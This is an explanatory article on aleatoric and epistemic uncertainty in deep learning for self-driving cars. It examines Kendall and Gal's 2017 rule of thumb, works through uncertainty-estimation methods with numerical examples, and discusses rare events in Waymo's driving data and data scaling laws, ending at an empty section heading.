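# Which Uncertainty Matters in Self-Driving Cars and Other Safety-Critical Systems, with Much Data and with Little

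## What are aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and how does a neural network estimate them?

A machine-learning system makes predictions from data, such as the position of a pedestrian from a camera image. A prediction can be wrong, and in a car or a hospital it helps to estimate how wrong it might be. Researchers usually divide this uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin for dice) comes from noise or missing information in the data. Epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek for knowledge) comes from what the model has not learned.

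In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) advised concentrating on aleatoric uncertainty with large datasets and in real-time systems, and on epistemic uncertainty with small datasets and in safety-critical systems. Engineers still repeat this rule of thumb, but both parts of it apply to a self-driving car, which has huge datasets, must react within a fraction of a second and can kill people.

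### Noise in the data, gaps in the model

Suppose a car drives towards a pedestrian in thick fog, and its camera records a grey smear that might be a person or a signpost. Training on another million foggy images would not recover the detail that the fog hid in this one. The uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that more examples of the same kind would not reduce it, although a second sensor might still detect the pedestrian. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Harakeh and colleagues, 2020) gives two more examples: a colour camera at night, and a distant object that returns only a few reflections to the car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

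Noise of this kind varies from one input to the next. Statisticians call it heteroscedastic, as opposed to homoscedastic noise, which is the same for every input. Kendall and Gal give the example of a network that estimates depth from a single picture. Its estimates should have low uncertainty for a richly textured scene with strong perspective lines and very high uncertainty for a blank wall.

Epistemic uncertainty can be high even on a clear day. Volvo's animal-detection system worked on Swedish moose, but in 2017 its engineers were struggling to make it work on kangaroos. The system used the ground as a reference to judge an animal's distance, according to ITS International's *kangaroos confusing autonomous vehicles*, so a kangaroo in mid-hop looked further away than it was and then closer when it landed. Mogg reported for Digital Trends that kangaroos were also hard to identify because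 their shape changes as they sit, stand and move. Neither account points to a bad sensor reading. The problem was in the software, and the uncertainty was epistemic because footage of kangaroos or a better way of judging distance could reduce it.

Some gaps in knowledge close within minutes. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a car that calculates its speed from the turning of its wheels, for which it needs their exact diameter. The diameter is quite uncertain just after the car starts and becomes less uncertain with every measurement on the road.

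The textbook statement of the distinction comes from *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), which compares a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give each answer a probability of one half, as for the coin. They could look up the word in a dictionary, but no book would settle the coin toss. Predictive uncertainty, or total uncertainty, includes uncertainty from every source, and here it is the same in both cases. It also applies to a single prediction. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a patient wants to know how reliable a test result is in her own case, and she can't learn that from the test's average reliability.

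An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those on which the model trained. Which inputs qualify depends on the training set. Feng and colleagues note, for example, that motorised tricycles are common in Asian cities but exceedingly rare in Western Europe. Researchers use benchmarks to test driving networks on such inputs. Fishyscapes, included in the survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), places objects such as aircraft, cats and sofas in street scenes. These objects fall outside the 19 classes in Cityscapes, a standard set of street images. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes other benchmarks that use boxes and debris on the road. Inputs that do appear in the training data can also cause trouble if they are rare. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that animals crossing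 the road appear too seldom in driving data. A good estimator should give high epistemic uncertainty in all these cases, but there is no guarantee that it will.

These definitions are standard, and recent driving research still starts from them, including *UECP* (2026), a paper on vehicles that pool their sensor data. However, Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) warn in *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists, that the distinction can be ambiguous and that authors use the terms inconsistently.

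### How a network learns to predict noise

A network that predicts a quantity, say the distance to a pedestrian, normally outputs one number, μ. Training adjusts the network so that the squared error (y − μ)² is small on average, where y is the true distance. To get an estimate of the noise as well, engineers add a second output, a variance σ² that can differ from image to image, and train both outputs together on this loss:

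L = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

Apart from a constant, this is the negative log-likelihood of a bell curve with centre μ and variance σ². Training requires only the true distances, not labels for the true noise in each image, which would be impossible to obtain. The network learns the variance by balancing the two terms.

If the prediction for an image is off by 2 metres and the network predicts a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, the first term is 50 and the whole loss is about 48. With a standard deviation of 100 metres, the first term is almost zero, but the second is 4.6. The loss is lowest, at about 1.2, when the standard deviation is 2 metres. The minimum is always where the predicted variance equals the squared error or, over many similar images, their average squared error. The first term therefore penalises a variance that is too small for the network's errors, and the logarithm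 penalises one that is too large. Without the logarithm, the network could bring its loss to zero by predicting infinite noise everywhere.

The loss discourages the network from predicting zero noise, except when the network fits a training example exactly. The first term is then zero, and the loss keeps falling as the variance shrinks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, add a minimum variance, for example one millionth, and acknowledge that this kind of training might overfit. Kendall and Gal have the network output the logarithm of the variance, which avoids a division by zero.

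Dividing by σ² in the loss also reduces the weight of noisy examples in training, so a wrong label or an image too unclear to interpret does less damage. Kendall and Gal call this learned attenuation. In their street scenes, the predicted noise was highest at the edges of objects and far from the camera. *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (2018) found a similar pattern in a lidar system for detecting vehicles, where the noise estimate increased with distance and occlusion. Modelling the noise also improved detection by 1 to 5 percent.

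A network that learns to estimate noise from its own errors is less dependable when a sensor fails badly, because the damaged data may hold too little evidence to learn from. In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) address this by simulating thirteen kinds of fault, such as mud on the lens or a blocked wedge of the lidar's view, and recording how badly each pixel is damaged. They train the network to predict higher variance where the recorded damage is worse, and the driving system gives less weight to regions with high predicted variance. This improved driving in the CARLA simulator under camera faults, lidar faults and both together.

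In classification, the network ends in a softmax, a function that turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. A probability of 0.5 for "pedestrian" already expresses noise of a sort, but a probability of 0.99 does not prove that the input resembles the training data. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) explain why in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. The softmax extends whatever trend the network learned, so an input far from all the training data can still get a probability near 1. The learned variance has the same limitation. The softmax probabilities and the learned variance both come from one fixed set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so neither shows what an equally good set would have predicted.

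### Bayesian networks, dropout and ensembles

Many different settings of a neural network's weights fit a given training set about equally well. Their predictions agree on inputs like those in the training set, because the data constrain them there, but can differ on other inputs. The common methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty all approximate how much these predictions differ.

A Bayesian neural network does this in principle exactly. It has a probability distribution over each weight in place of a single number. Before training, the distribution is a broad guess, the prior. The training data narrow it to a posterior, written p(W | D) for weights W and data D, which gives high probability to the weights that explain the data well. To predict an outcome y for an input x, the method averages over every possible setting:

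p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, W) p(W | D) dW

With millions of weights, nobody can compute the posterior or this integral exactly, so all practical methods approximate them. Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide epistemic uncertainty into doubt about whether the chosen type of model suits the problem and doubt about which model of that type is best. A distribution over weights captures only the second kind. If every version of the network estimates distance using the ground as a reference, they may all get the hopping kangaroo's distance wrong in the same way.

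Monte Carlo dropout is the easiest approximation to set up. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of the network at each step to keep the network from fitting its training data too closely. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani leave it on and run the same input through the network many times, with different units switched off each time. They use the average of the outputs as the prediction and the spread as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. They also proved that training with dropout amounts to approximate Bayesian inference, which gives the method a theoretical basis.

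In one of their experiments, they trained networks on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii and had them predict values far beyond the period of the data. With ordinary dropout, the network gave a senseless value and no warning. With Monte Carlo dropout, the value was still senseless, but the answers varied widely from run to run, which showed that nobody should rely on the prediction.

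An ensemble uses several separate networks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five networks of the same design, each starting from different random weights and training on the whole dataset in a different order. The traditional alternative, bootstrapping, trains each network on a random sample drawn with replacement. Such a sample contains only about 63 percent of the distinct examples, and bootstrapping gave worse results in their experiments. Each network learns its own noise estimate with the loss given above, so the ensemble yields five predictions and five variances.

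They tried this on a toy problem with twenty noisy points along a cubic curve. Training the networks to learn the variance of the noise gave better uncertainty estimates than relying only on the disagreement among networks trained in the ordinary way. Combining several of the variance-learning networks helped most far from the data.

However, how much the networks disagree also depends on how they were trained. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) point out in *JUCAL* that the learning rate, dropout rate and other training settings change how diverse an ensemble is, and that engineers usually choose those settings for other reasons. Five networks can agree because the data leave little room for doubt, or because their training made them too similar. Both methods also multiply the computation required, a serious concern in a moving vehicle.

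### Splitting the total in two

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be calculated separately once there are several predictions for the same input. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) describe the two usual methods in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*.

For quantities such as distance, the split uses the variance:

total variance = mean of the predicted variances + variance of the predicted means

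The total variance of an ensemble of networks has two parts. The aleatoric part is the average noise variance the networks predict, and the epistemic part is the variance among their central predictions. Suppose three networks all put a pedestrian at 20 metres, each with a variance of 25. The total is 25, all of it aleatoric. If they instead put the pedestrian at 14, 20 and 26 metres, each with a variance of 1, the total is still 25 (a standard deviation of 5 metres), but 24 of it is epistemic.

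For classes, the usual measure is entropy. The entropy of a set of probabilities is H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. With two possible answers it runs from 0, when one of them is certain, to 1, when they are equally likely. The split is:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + mutual information

The average entropy is the aleatoric part, and the mutual information is the epistemic part. The mutual information measures how much we would learn about which model's weights are right by learning the true answer. If all the models make the same prediction, the true answer cannot help us tell them apart, so the mutual information is zero.

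Consider two groups of three models, each deciding whether an object is a pedestrian:

| Probability of a pedestrian | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05, 0.5, 0.95 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The average probability is 0.5 in both rows, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit in both. In the first row, each model has an entropy of 1 bit, so the epistemic part is 0. In the second row, the entropies are 0.29, 1 and 0.29 bits. Their average is 0.52 bits, and the remaining 0.48 bits come from disagreement between the models. A car that used only the average probability would treat the two objects alike. Heiss and colleagues compare the first case to visiting several doctors who are all too unsure to make a diagnosis, and the second to visiting several who each make a firm diagnosis that contradicts the others.

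Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty can be useful in practice. Depeweg and colleagues generated 750 data points clustered in three places, with noise that varied along the curve. Epistemic uncertainty was highest in the gaps between the clusters, where new data would help most, but those gaps could not be identified from total uncertainty. They then had a program choose new points to collect on three small problems. Choosing by epistemic uncertainty produced clearly better models than choosing by total uncertainty on two of the problems, and models about as good on the third. These were toy problems with few dimensions, however, and Depeweg and colleagues note that entropy is hard to estimate in problems with more.

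### Calibration

These uncertainty estimates are of little use if they are systematically too high or too low. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that an old five-layer image classifier was nearly calibrated, while a more accurate network with 110 layers was substantially overconfident. A simple correction called temperature scaling worked well on most of their datasets. It divides the network's raw scores by one number, chosen using data held back from training. According to work reviewed in *VOLTA* (2026), some newer designs, including Vision Transformers, are both highly accurate and well calibrated.

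Calibration is an average over a dataset. Heiss and colleagues warn that a network can therefore be well calibrated overall while being too cautious on familiar inputs and overconfident on out-of-distribution ones. A single correction factor cannot fix this, because it raises or lowers the uncertainty on every input together. They instead adjust an ensemble with two factors, one for the noise that each member predicts and one for the disagreement among members. This beat the single factor on text-classification tasks, the only kind they tested.

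## What is the usual rule, and what evidence was it based on?

Kendall and Gal ended their 2017 paper with four recommendations about which uncertainty to model, and gave a reason for each.

| Setting | Uncertainty to model | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Large datasets | Aleatoric | Plenty of data removes most epistemic uncertainty |
| Real-time systems | Aleatoric | It does not require running the network many times |
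| Safety-critical systems | Epistemic | Recognising inputs unlike the training data requires it |
| Small datasets | Epistemic | The training data are sparse |

But they immediately added that the two kinds of model "are not mutually exclusive", and their best results in labelling images came from networks that estimated both kinds of uncertainty.

### An older argument about safety and scale

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) had already made part of this argument. It defined safety as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful events. Risk is the expected harm when we know the probabilities. Under epistemic uncertainty, we don't know them, or know them only in part, because we lack knowledge that someone could in principle obtain. A Bayesian neural network uses a milder notion of epistemic uncertainty, representing it as another probability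 distribution, over the weights. Varshney acknowledged that some decision theorists think probability can capture all uncertainty, but still treated risk and epistemic uncertainty as distinct.

Varshney then compared high-stakes applications with low-stakes ones. In medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing, a wrong prediction can do profound harm, and the training data may not represent the people whose cases come up. The low-stakes applications include choosing the top news story on a web portal and deciding how far to compress a video stream. A badly chosen story is not a safety hazard, and a portal can train on billions of data points and check its average performance on millions of clicks. Epistemic uncertainty is therefore less common in the low-stakes group. Varshney noted that there was no reason to expect in advance that the dangerous applications would also be the uncertain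 ones.

A self-driving car does not fit this pattern, because it has a huge amount of data and its mistakes can kill. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) explicitly addressed such cases in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*. They wrote that large-scale applications have little epistemic uncertainty, but they meant those with large test sets and the ability to explore the range of possible inputs. They did not include self-driving cars and surgical robots, because these systems have so many possible outcomes that training samples cannot cover even a modest share of them. Where there are no samples, the prediction depends entirely on assumptions built into the model.

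Varshney and Alemzadeh judged a dataset by how much of the world it covers. Kendall and Gal, who cite neither paper, wrote only of large and small datasets, which made the rule easier to remember but harder to apply to a car.

### The accuracy scores

To compare the two kinds of uncertainty, Kendall and Gal trained four versions of a network: an ordinary one, one that also learned the noise in its data, one that used Monte Carlo dropout with 50 runs per image, and one that did both. For street scenes they used CamVid, a set of 367 training images and 233 test images taken by day and at dusk. The networks assigned every pixel to one of 11 classes. They were scored by intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area the two regions cover together.

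The ordinary network scored 67.1 percent. Learning the noise alone raised the score to 67.4, Monte Carlo dropout alone raised it to 67.2, and using both raised it to 67.5, a record for the dataset at the time. Kendall and Gal concluded that aleatoric uncertainty mattered more for this application, and took the result as a sign that epistemic uncertainty mostly disappears "in this large data setting".

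It is odd to call 367 images a large dataset. One reason to do so is that every pixel is labelled, which gives about 63 million labelled pixels at the resolution used. But neighbouring pixels are nearly identical, and 367 images can show only a limited range of streets.

The difference between the two methods is also tiny. Learning the noise beat Monte Carlo dropout by 0.2 points, the same margin by which Kendall and Gal's version of the ordinary network beat the original version of that design. They give one score per network, with no range from repeated training, so the order of the two methods on CamVid could be luck. Luck is less likely because the order was the same, with larger gaps, on a second dataset, NYUv2, which has 1,449 images of indoor scenes and was used with 40 classes. There the ordinary network scored 36.5, dropout 36.7, learning the noise 37.1 and both together 37.3.

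Even a reliable difference in accuracy would be indirect evidence about how much epistemic uncertainty remains. Learning the noise improves accuracy by giving noisy examples less weight, and Monte Carlo dropout improves it by averaging many slightly different networks. Averaging adds little if the networks agree, which could happen because little epistemic uncertainty remains or because the 50 networks are too similar to reflect it.

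In a third test, the networks estimated depth from single pictures in Make3D, a dataset with 400 training images. Here the result depends on how one measures the error:

| Network | Relative error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.167 | 3.92 |
| Learned noise | 0.149 | 3.93 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.162 | 3.87 |
| Both | 0.149 | 4.08 |

Learning the noise clearly reduced the relative error, which compares each mistake with the true distance. It did not reduce the root-mean-square error, in which a few large mistakes count heavily. On that measure, dropout did best and the combination did worst. These figures don't support a general ranking of the two uncertainties.

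### What happened with more data

Kendall and Gal tested the dataset recommendations more directly by training on a quarter, a half and all of each training set and seeing how each estimate changed. They also tested some of the networks on NYUv2's indoor pictures, which are unlike anything in the outdoor training data. The figures are averages over all pixels.

| Training data | Test images | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
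|---|---|---|---|
| Make3D, a quarter | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Make3D, half | Make3D | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| Make3D, all | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Make3D, a quarter | NYUv2 | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| Make3D, all | NYUv2 | 0.461 | 4.87 |
| CamVid, a quarter | CamVid | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| CamVid, half | CamVid | 0.156 | 1.66 |
| CamVid, all | CamVid | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| CamVid, a quarter | NYUv2 | 0.247 | 10.9 |
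| CamVid, all | NYUv2 | 0.264 | 11.8 |

For Make3D, both columns are variances. For CamVid, the aleatoric column is an entropy, and the epistemic column is 1,000 times the variance of the network's raw scores.

On familiar images, the trend matches the rule. With four times as much data, epistemic variance fell by 64 percent on Make3D and by 31 percent on CamVid. Aleatoric variance hardly changed on Make3D. On CamVid it rose by almost half and then fell back, so "relatively constant" describes it only loosely, but it did not decline steadily.

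On Make3D, the estimated epistemic variance fell as data was added, but with all the data it was still nearly six times the aleatoric variance. Some of that may be because the dataset has no labels for anything more than 70 metres away. Kendall and Gal report that these distances dominate the epistemic uncertainty in their sample pictures. On CamVid, the dataset behind their remark about large data, the two uncertainties are reported in different units, so we can't tell from the figures which was larger.

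The accuracy scores from the same experiment are more informative. The CamVid network scored 57.2 with a quarter of the images, 62.9 with half and 67.5 with all of them. The last doubling added 4.6 points, more than ten times the gain from modelling both uncertainties. A network that improves this much when its data double would probably improve further with more, and error that more data would remove is epistemic by definition. CamVid is therefore weak evidence for what happens when data are plentiful. It looks more like a small dataset on which Monte Carlo dropout brought little benefit.

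### Unfamiliar images

The safety recommendation is based on tests in which networks trained on outdoor pictures were given indoor ones. With all the training data, the Make3D network's epistemic variance rose from 2.78 on outdoor pictures to 4.87 on indoor ones. The CamVid network's variance rose from 1.36 to 11.8, almost nine times as high.

Kendall and Gal also state that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on such images. That is correct for Make3D, where it fell slightly, but wrong for CamVid, where it more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264. It rose similarly for the network trained on a quarter of CamVid. One plausible explanation is that when a network trained on street scenes is given an image of a kitchen, often none of its 11 classes gets a clearly higher probability than the rest, which raises the entropy. Epistemic uncertainty was the stronger signal in this experiment, which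 is a good reason to want it in a safety-critical system, but aleatoric uncertainty also gave some warning.

In the Make3D rows, epistemic variance on the indoor pictures dropped from 15.0 to 4.87 when the outdoor training data grew fourfold, although the network had still never trained on an indoor picture. It may have learned something about depth that also holds indoors, or it may have become confident without good reason. The table has no depth errors for the indoor pictures, so it doesn't show which happened. In either case, the variance on these unfamiliar pictures was now lower than the 7.73 that the network trained on less data had on familiar ones. An engineer who had chosen an alarm threshold for that earlier network would have to choose it again after retraining.

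Telling streets from living rooms is also an easy test. A car is more likely to meet a strange object on an ordinary road, where most of the picture looks familiar. Averages over whole datasets don't show how many such objects an alarm would catch or how often it would go off for nothing. A few of Kendall and Gal's pictures are encouraging. In one street scene, the network missed a footpath, and its epistemic uncertainty was high there while its aleatoric uncertainty was not. In an indoor scene, epistemic uncertainty was higher on people, who were rare in the training set. These are selected examples, so they can't show how often the idea works.

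On familiar images, the two estimates were nearly interchangeable. Kendall and Gal discarded progressively more of the most uncertain pixels and measured accuracy on the rest. Accuracy improved in the same way whether the network used only learned noise or only Monte Carlo dropout. They suggest that each estimate partly compensates when the other is missing. This result supports the advice for real-time systems better than the accuracy scores do. For an engineer who only wants to know which pixels to distrust in an ordinary scene, learned noise does about as well as Monte Carlo dropout, which takes more computation.

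Later work has questioned the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and with it what each estimate measures. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts) argues that popular definitions of the two terms contradict each other, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) treats the split as a modelling convention.

### Size, cost and detection

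The word "important" has three meanings in the rule. In the recommendations about large and small datasets, the important uncertainty is the one that makes up more of the total. In the recommendation about real-time systems, it is the one that is faster to compute, because a network can output its noise estimate in a single run, while 50 runs of dropout often took Kendall and Gal about 50 times as long. In the recommendation about safety-critical systems, it is the one that can reveal when an input is unlike the training data.

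With a large dataset, average epistemic variance can be small because unfamiliar inputs are rare, but those inputs can still be dangerous. Suppose a car processes 10,000 camera frames. The aleatoric variance is 1 in every frame. The epistemic variance is 0.1 in 9,990 frames and 50 in the other ten, which are unfamiliar. Epistemic variance then averages about 0.15 over the journey, and an engineer who looked only at the averages might leave it out. Yet in the ten frames where the car most needs a warning, epistemic variance is 50 times the aleatoric variance.

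A self-driving car matches every row of the rule. The rule favours aleatoric uncertainty because the car has large datasets and real-time software, and epistemic uncertainty because its mistakes can be dangerous. The recommendation for small datasets also applies in a sense, because a dataset with millions of frames may contain only a handful of kangaroos. Counting the recommendations on each side would not resolve the conflict, because an engineer can accept that epistemic uncertainty is small on most roads and still need to estimate it for the exceptions.

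The argument from computing time is the least permanent of the three. It depends on the method and the computer, and a faster method would remove it even if the data and the danger stayed the same. Kendall and Gal seem to have seen it this way. They open with a fatal crash in 2016 involving an assisted driving system, and in their conclusion they write that real-time Bayesian tools could have averted it. They therefore call finding a way to estimate epistemic uncertainty in real time an important task for future research. They advised using aleatoric models in real-time systems because of the computing limits of 2017, not because such systems have no need for epistemic uncertainty.

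In the same year, the two researchers and their co-authors published a paper on self-driving cars, *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues). They proposed that every part of the driving software should estimate its uncertainty and pass it on to the next part. They wanted to capture both kinds of uncertainty rather than choose between them, and described epistemic uncertainty as a measure of "familiarity", or how close a new situation is to earlier ones.

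They illustrated this with an imaginary junction, where an oncoming car is about to turn across the road but the perception software fails to detect its flashing indicator. If the software passes on only its best guess, the next stage gets no sign that the car may turn. If it also passes on its uncertainty, the next stage can give the turn some probability, and the self-driving car can slow down. They were proposing research and did not test the idea on a car. They warned that existing approximations can underestimate a model's uncertainty.

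### How later papers used the rule

Meyer and Thakurdesai (2019), engineers at Uber's self-driving unit, followed the half of the rule that favours aleatoric uncertainty. In *Learning an Uncertainty-Aware Object Detector for Autonomous Driving*, they modelled only aleatoric uncertainty, reasoning that a larger dataset cannot reduce it. They wrote that epistemic uncertainty is important when training data are limited, but called methods that run a network repeatedly "unsuitable for real-time autonomous systems". They treated uncertainty about out-of-distribution inputs as a third type and did not model it either. Although the paper is about detecting cars, cyclists and pedestrians, it does not mention the rule's recommendation about safety-critical systems.

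Their results are nonetheless better evidence for modelling noise in large datasets than anything from CamVid. They trained on 1.2 million lidar sweeps in which people had drawn a box around each object. They reasoned that the boxes are imprecise, and estimated how imprecise by combining the lidar points from many sweeps and checking how much of each box the points filled. They then trained the network to match a range of plausible boxes instead of a single exact one, so that predicting zero noise for an example it fits exactly no longer lowers the training loss.

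Average precision, a detection score out of 100, rose from 61.9 to 64.8 for bicycles and from 80.4 to 82.6 for pedestrians, but only from 85.3 to 85.7 for vehicles. So a better treatment of noise improved detection even with more than a million sweeps. Meyer and Thakurdesai believe that rare objects, such as bicycles, benefited because the new method is less prone to overfit noisy labels. They had no estimate of epistemic uncertainty, so their experiment doesn't show whether it matters more than noise.

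As recently as August 2026, Tao and colleagues, who trained a driving system on simulated sensor faults, argued that epistemic methods need too much computation to be attractive within the time limits of self-driving. They acknowledged that epistemic uncertainty can reveal a shift away from the training data. They also reported that their own single-run estimate, which is aleatoric, rises when faults are more severe than any in training. This gives some protection against unexpected faults, at least when they are worse versions of familiar ones.

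Other researchers kept the caveat, including Feng and colleagues. In their 2020 review of object detection, they say that capturing both kinds of uncertainty is crucial for safe autonomous driving, because one reflects the limits of the sensors and the other reflects how well the model fits its training data.

Nolde and Lasowski (2021), in *The Upper-Rhine Artificial Intelligence Symposium UR-AI 2021*, quoted all four recommendations and said Kendall and Gal had concluded that measuring both kinds of uncertainty is crucial for safe and reliable models. They then trained an ordinary network and a Bayesian one to recognise 14 chest diseases, using about 112,000 X-rays. The Bayesian network did poorly, with an AUC of 0.66 (guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1). Its average epistemic uncertainty was only 0.0085, compared with 0.2118 for aleatoric uncertainty.

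Those numbers fit the rule, since the dataset was large and the epistemic part was tiny, but the high aleatoric figure may partly reflect bad training. Nolde and Lasowski attributed it to the images' low resolution and to their nature, since they can include pacemakers. For each disease, however, the aleatoric part of their formula is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. On most test images the network gave every disease a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and a probability of 0.7 gives a value of 0.21. A badly trained network that outputs 0.7 for everything will therefore produce a high aleatoric figure even if the data are not noisy. The ordinary network scored 0.83 on the same collection of X-rays, so noise in the images cannot explain all of the Bayesian network's errors.

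## Does epistemic uncertainty disappear when there is plenty of data?

For a fixed quantity that engineers can observe again and again, it almost does. Suppose they want to know how often pedestrians at one crossing step out before the light changes, and the true probability is 0.1. They start from a uniform prior, which treats every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If they watch n pedestrians and k of them step out early, Bayes' rule gives an estimate m and a variance around it:

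m = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

posterior variance = m(1 − m) / (n + 3)

The posterior variance is epistemic because it measures doubt about the probability itself. The total variance in predicting whether the next pedestrian will step out (1) or wait (0) is m(1 − m), so the epistemic share is exactly 1/(n + 3).

| Pedestrians watched | Stepped out early | Estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate | Epistemic share of the variance |
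|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 33% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.003 | 0.01% |

The pedestrians remain just as unpredictable. Even if we knew the probability exactly, a single outcome would have a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. With 10,000 observations, nearly all the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, consistent with the 2017 rule.

### Rare events in a large dataset

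The n in the formula counts pedestrians at that crossing, so a million hours of motorway driving would not increase it. A system needs data on similar inputs to reduce its epistemic uncertainty about an input, and even a huge dataset may contain few of them.

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. An event that happens on average once every 10 million miles should have come up about 27 times over that distance. That is enough to estimate how often it happens to within about 20 percent, but 27 examples are a tiny training set for a network that must recognise the event in any light and from any angle.

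The fleet may never have met some rarer events. If something happens once in a billion miles, there is a 76 percent chance that it did not happen in 271 million. One kind of event this rare hardly matters, but there may be many. If there were 1,000 equally rare kinds, the fleet would meet one of them about every million miles, or about four times a week at the 4 million miles a week Waymo reported in its 170-million-mile update. About three of those four would be of a kind it had never met.

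The figure of 1,000 is invented, but Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a similar situation. The company deals with one-in-a-million events every week and considers it impossible to find every edge case on the road, so it uses simulation to look for rare events before its cars encounter them. Simulation can fill some of the gaps in the road data, but only if the simulator can produce the missing events.

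The relevant mileage is even smaller for events specific to one city. By December 2025, Waymo had driven 68.6 million miles in Phoenix and about 53.5 million in San Francisco, its two largest markets, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. An event that happens only in San Francisco, once every 10 million miles, would have occurred about five times.

In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how little of Waymo's driving is unusual. They searched 6,391,012 miles of recent logs for difficult scenes, such as roadworks, animals or furniture on the road, and cars cutting in. An automatic search selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1 percent. Human reviewers kept about 30 percent of those, leaving roughly 2,000 miles, or 0.03 percent of the total. Random sampling would take about 3,000 miles to find each useful one. The true share of unusual scenes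 could be higher, because the search relied on criteria that people wrote in advance and on labels from existing perception software, so it could miss a scene that the software misread.

Driving more is an inefficient way to close these gaps. *Dash2Sim* (2026) explains that each extra hour from a fleet consists mostly of common scenes, so rare ones become increasingly expensive to collect. This holds even within a fixed operating domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions in which an automated vehicle is allowed to drive. Choosing which data to add works better. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites Zheng and colleagues, who found that adding rare scenarios was more effective than adding random ones. Two datasets of the same size can therefore leave very different amounts of epistemic uncertainty.

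### How driving models improve with scale

If a large dataset had removed all epistemic uncertainty, more data would not improve the model. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on between 16 and 8,192 hours of NVIDIA's driving data. The networks used camera images to predict the path the human driver took over the next three seconds. Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours cut the average error at the end of the path by 2.6 percent, from 0.936 to 0.912 metres.

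More data still helped, then, but not by much. Naumann and colleagues fitted a curve to their results and estimated how many more hours further improvements would take:

| Further reduction in error | Additional hours of driving |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 4,000 |
| 3% | about 29,000 |
| 5% | about 273,000 |

Even these figures are probably optimistic. The same kind of curve, fitted to the smaller datasets, predicted that 4,793 hours would reach an error that actually took 8,192 hours.

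The average error mostly reflects lane keeping, which made up 91.8 percent of the data. Lane changes made up 3 percent and turns 5.2 percent. With all 8,192 hours of data, the error was 0.88 metres for lane keeping, 1.54 for lane changes and 1.73 for turns. Lane changes and turns may also be harder to predict, so their scarcity may not explain the whole difference.

Naumann and colleagues' curve levels off about 6.6 percent below the error at 8,192 hours. It is tempting to read this floor as the aleatoric uncertainty, which no amount of driving would remove. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, faced the same question at Waymo with a far larger dataset of 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles. They trained 84 models to predict how nearby road users would move over the next 11 seconds. The loss L fell with the computing power C used in training,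 following this curve:

L(C) = aC^b + L∞

Here b is negative, so as C grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches L∞. Failures in simulated driving fell in a similar way. Baniodeh and colleagues say that L∞ could be the entropy of the data, which would make it purely aleatoric. (They call this the "epistemic irreducible loss", the reverse of the usual terminology.) But they leave the question open and also suggest other causes, including the limited size of the dataset, overlap between training examples and the limited information the model received from the perception software.

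They also found that, for a given amount of computing, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so it used more of its computing on data. They suggest this may be because driving models need more data to learn less common behaviour. If so, even 5.6 million miles is not yet plenty of data.

### Changing conditions and models that are too simple

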